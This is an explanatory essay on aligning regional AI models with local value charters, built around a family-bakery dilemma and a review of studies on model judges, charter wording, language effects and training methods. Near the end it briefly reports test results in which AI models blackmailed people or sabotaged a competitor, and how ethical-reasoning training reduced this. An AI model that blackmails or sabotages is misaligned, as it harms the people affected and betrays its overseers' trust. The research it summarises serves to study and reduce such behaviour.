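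A judge can have a similar effect. When Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good examples for training, Anthropic's general preference model did worse than a model judge given specific instructions. They suspect that the preference model was poor at judging how an AI should behave in those situations. Apertus uses Qwen judges, so it has a similar risk.

Some evidence suggests that leading models tend to give individualist advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three of them for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including a choice between a career and parents' wishes, on behalf of users from ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. It was 1.85 points more individualist for Nigeria and 0.43 points less for Japan.

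The size of that gap is uncertain. For example, the study compared advice about arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce, but someone can accept divorce and still want their parents to choose their spouse. The two model judges' ratings were also only moderately correlated (0.575).

Developers could test whether a judge is responsible for the bakery answer by training the same base model twice, with a different judge each time but the same questions and candidate answers. A simpler check would be to have residents score the same answers. If residents prefer the balanced answer and the judge prefers "follow your own path", the judge is at least partly responsible.

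### Principles that ask for the most or the least

Anthropic's earlier charter included principles such as choosing the response that is "least racist or sexist", in Fortune's wording (2026). Pourdavood argues that such principles push a model to an extreme because they don't specify how much is enough.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let $a$ be how far an answer favours the daughter's independence, from 0 (take over the bakery) to 1 (go to college). One principle asks for the answer most respectful of autonomy and gives a reward of $a$. Another asks for the answer most respectful of family ties and gives $1-a$. If the judge uses the autonomy principle in a share $w$ of comparisons, the average reward is

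$$R = wa + (1-w)(1-a)$$

When $w$ is 0.5, every answer gets a reward of 0.5, so the principles give no guidance and the model's answer depends on its earlier leanings. When $w$ is 0.55, the best possible answer is $a = 1$, which ignores the family, so a small imbalance between the principles produces a one-sided answer. Real judges may be less extreme, since a tenth mention of independence probably adds little to an answer's score. A principle of giving "due weight" to both claims would put the highest reward somewhere in the middle.

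The evidence that this happened to Claude is weak. Its survey answers often fell outside the range of national averages, as we would expect from the wording. But on a standard measure of values such as tolerance and individual freedom, it scored 1.881, higher than all 90 countries but only slightly above Denmark's 1.869. It also gave casual sex a 5 out of 10, which isn't extreme. Models from other developers also gave extreme answers, and Pourdavood acknowledges that pretraining and human feedback may have contributed.

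Anthropic dropped its list in January 2026, but comparing Claude before and after wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the company also changed much else. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, with judges whose instructions are identical except that one uses "most respectful of" where the other uses "gives due weight to".

### Principles that conflict or leave a case open

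The clause doesn't specify what to do when family ties and autonomy conflict. Larger developers' documents have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and had models write requests in which two of those values conflicted. They gave more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve leading models and rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

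Three model judges then decided whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the company's Model Spec. On the requests where the five models disagreed most, a majority of judges found every answer non-compliant or doubtful 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. If five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every principle in the Spec. But some of the requests may have been harder than others, so the figures don't prove that conflicts in the Spec caused the disagreement.

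The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged problems in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. One parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, because they conflicted with the family's beliefs, and the model supplied it. The o3 judge accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. If a clause about family and autonomy can be read in such different ways, training on a judge's scores will reward whichever reading that judge adopts.

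*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares this with the position of a court. It cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers can't foresee every situation or know in advance what they would want in it. When the rules and earlier decisions don't settle a case, judges have to balance the competing interests themselves. The residents who wrote the clause may never have considered parents who have no pension and need the bakery's income. But a court normally explains how it balanced the interests, so later courts can follow or distinguish the decision, whereas a model judge that returns only a number provides no reasoning for later decisions to follow.

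Developers can test whether the clause is at fault without retraining the model. They would show residents one answer that favours the college, one that favours the bakery and one that weighs both, and ask which ones comply. If most residents accept all three, the model hasn't departed from the clause, and the drafters need to make the clause more specific. If residents agree that only the balanced answer complies, the training is probably at fault.

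### The same clause in another language

Developers may write the charter and most of the training answers in one language and assume the model will apply them in every other language. The daughter might then get balanced advice in English but different advice in her own language.

Jeripity Venkata's most useful comparison changed only the language, keeping the dilemma and stated country the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.144 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.139 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice showed no clear difference. These shifts are small on a five-point scale, but measuring them doesn't depend on the doubtful match with survey questions.

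Asking questions in the local language seems to help models reflect differences between societies, though not very accurately. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared English and local-language questions in 16 societies. Models underestimated how much norms vary between societies, and using the local language removed between 22% and 69% of that shortfall, depending on the model. Even then, the differences in the models' answers had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.43 with the real differences between societies.

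In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models averaged about 47.5% for cultural sensitivity in both English and local languages, but they scored higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and lower for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. A regional model may have an advantage in its home language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that models built in China, France and the United Arab Emirates gained more than other models from questions in their home language, although it tested cultural knowledge rather than values.

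None of these studies measured whether training on a charter carries over between languages. To find out, a developer could ask the bakery question in every language before and after training. If the English answer moves towards the charter and the Tamil answer does not, the training has failed to carry over to Tamil. If neither moves, the developer should look for another cause first.

### Decided cases and stated priorities

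If the clause is too vague, its drafters could attach decided cases to it. In one case, a panel of residents might decide that the model should help the daughter compare the college and the bakery without choosing for her. In another, her parents would lose their home if the bakery closed, and the panel might want the model to raise that early. A judge would learn more about the clause from the two cases together than from either value alone.

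*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes cases as a complement to principles, since each decision narrows what a principle can mean. Developers are also interested in cases. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed the potential for a body of "case law" around Claude's charter. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a set of tests for OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company revises the spec when it finds cases that need clearer guidance. But neither of the last two sources shows that attaching cases to a charter makes a model follow it better, and no regional project appears to have tried it. A project could start by checking whether judges agree with each other, and with residents, more often when they have the cases.

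Stating priorities would deal with the conflict more directly. Anthropic's current charter (2026) gives Claude factors and priorities to weigh, and reserves absolute rules for a few things Claude should never do. A strict order would work badly in the bakery case, because if autonomy always came first, the model would favour the college even if the daughter had little interest in engineering and her parents faced ruin. A conditional priority would work better, such as one that leaves the decision to the daughter but has the model discuss any serious harm to her parents. The Apertus team asked Swiss residents to rank its charter's articles but didn't give the ranking to the judge, so the effect of stated priorities on a regional model remains untested.

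### Local people checking the judge

Regional projects have asked local people to check parts of their training process, but not the most important part, which is the model judge's scoring of answers. Volunteers at Swiss universities labelled which questions were controversial, and three Sri Lankans labelled news reports. Neither project published a comparison of the judge's scores with local people's scores for the same answers.

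Such a comparison should record the direction of the judge's mistakes as well as their number. A judge that scores some family-minded answers too high and others too low adds noise, which partly averages out over many examples. If the judge instead takes a point off whenever an answer mentions duty, training will teach the model to stop mentioning duty. Residents would need to check the judge separately in each language and on each major topic, because it may score answers about taxes fairly but not answers about families.

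Training on local data doesn't remove the need for this check. Yao and colleagues compared models with real participants. Even the Singaporean model and the 22 country-specific versions of a Qwen model matched the questionnaire answers less closely than random subsets of the participants did.

### Teaching the reasons

Of these remedies, explaining why an action is right has the best evidence. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in their tests, such as sabotaging a competitor. This reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

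Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice was even more efficient. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its charter. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

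The researchers also trained models on documents about the charter and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from training on charter documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

For the bakery, this suggests writing answers that explain why the daughter's choice matters and what she owes her parents. But these tests measured blackmail and sabotage, which almost everyone condemns. Explanations may work less well when both sides have good reasons.

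de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a much simpler habit. They trained a small model to put the final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then checked whether it also did so on other subjects. With examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each example began with a sentence stating that it always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain, so some of the benefit may not come from the content of the reason.

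They also found that training could damage the student model's performance on difficult science questions when another model wrote the reasons. Mixing in the student's own answers to ordinary questions prevented most of the damage. Later training on harmless material could also erase the new behaviour, so a ministry that adapts a finished model to answer tax questions should retest it on family questions.

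Regional projects have tried similar remedies but haven't tested this one properly. The written advice used to train Apertus 1.5 was not required to explain the values behind the charter. The Sri Lankan examples explained how an event supported a value, but never why one value should take priority over another.

### Putting values into the pretraining text

A team that trains a model from scratch can add values much earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of the documents in a model's pretraining text. In each comment, an imagined assistant considered the preceding text in light of a charter. For instance, a memoir about a family shop might include a comment on what the children owed their parents and what they were free to refuse.

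The researchers compared models that received the comments throughout pretraining with models that received them only near the end. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning. Those that received the comments throughout did better on moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. Their advantage in avoiding risky choices was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 19 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text. Adding the comments near the end was enough, though, for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

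The model kept some of what it learned from the pretraining comments even where the fine-tuning didn't cover it. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the charter, the model still cited that article about 21% as often as before, while a model trained without the comments never cited it. But the improvement on moral dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers matched the assistant in the comments. Later training on chemistry also weakened the values, although mixing in a small amount of the earlier safety data largely restored them.

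These were small research models, and the researchers measured their values from the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice answers, so it isn't clear how the models would advise the daughter. The Swiss AI Initiative supported the work, but the researchers didn't test the method on Apertus, and no regional model appears to have used it. A project that adapts a finished foreign model can't use the full method, because that model has already been pretrained. A project that starts from scratch would have to decide who writes the comments. A Qwen model wrote them in this study, so copying the method exactly could build a foreign model's view of family duty into a regional model from the start.
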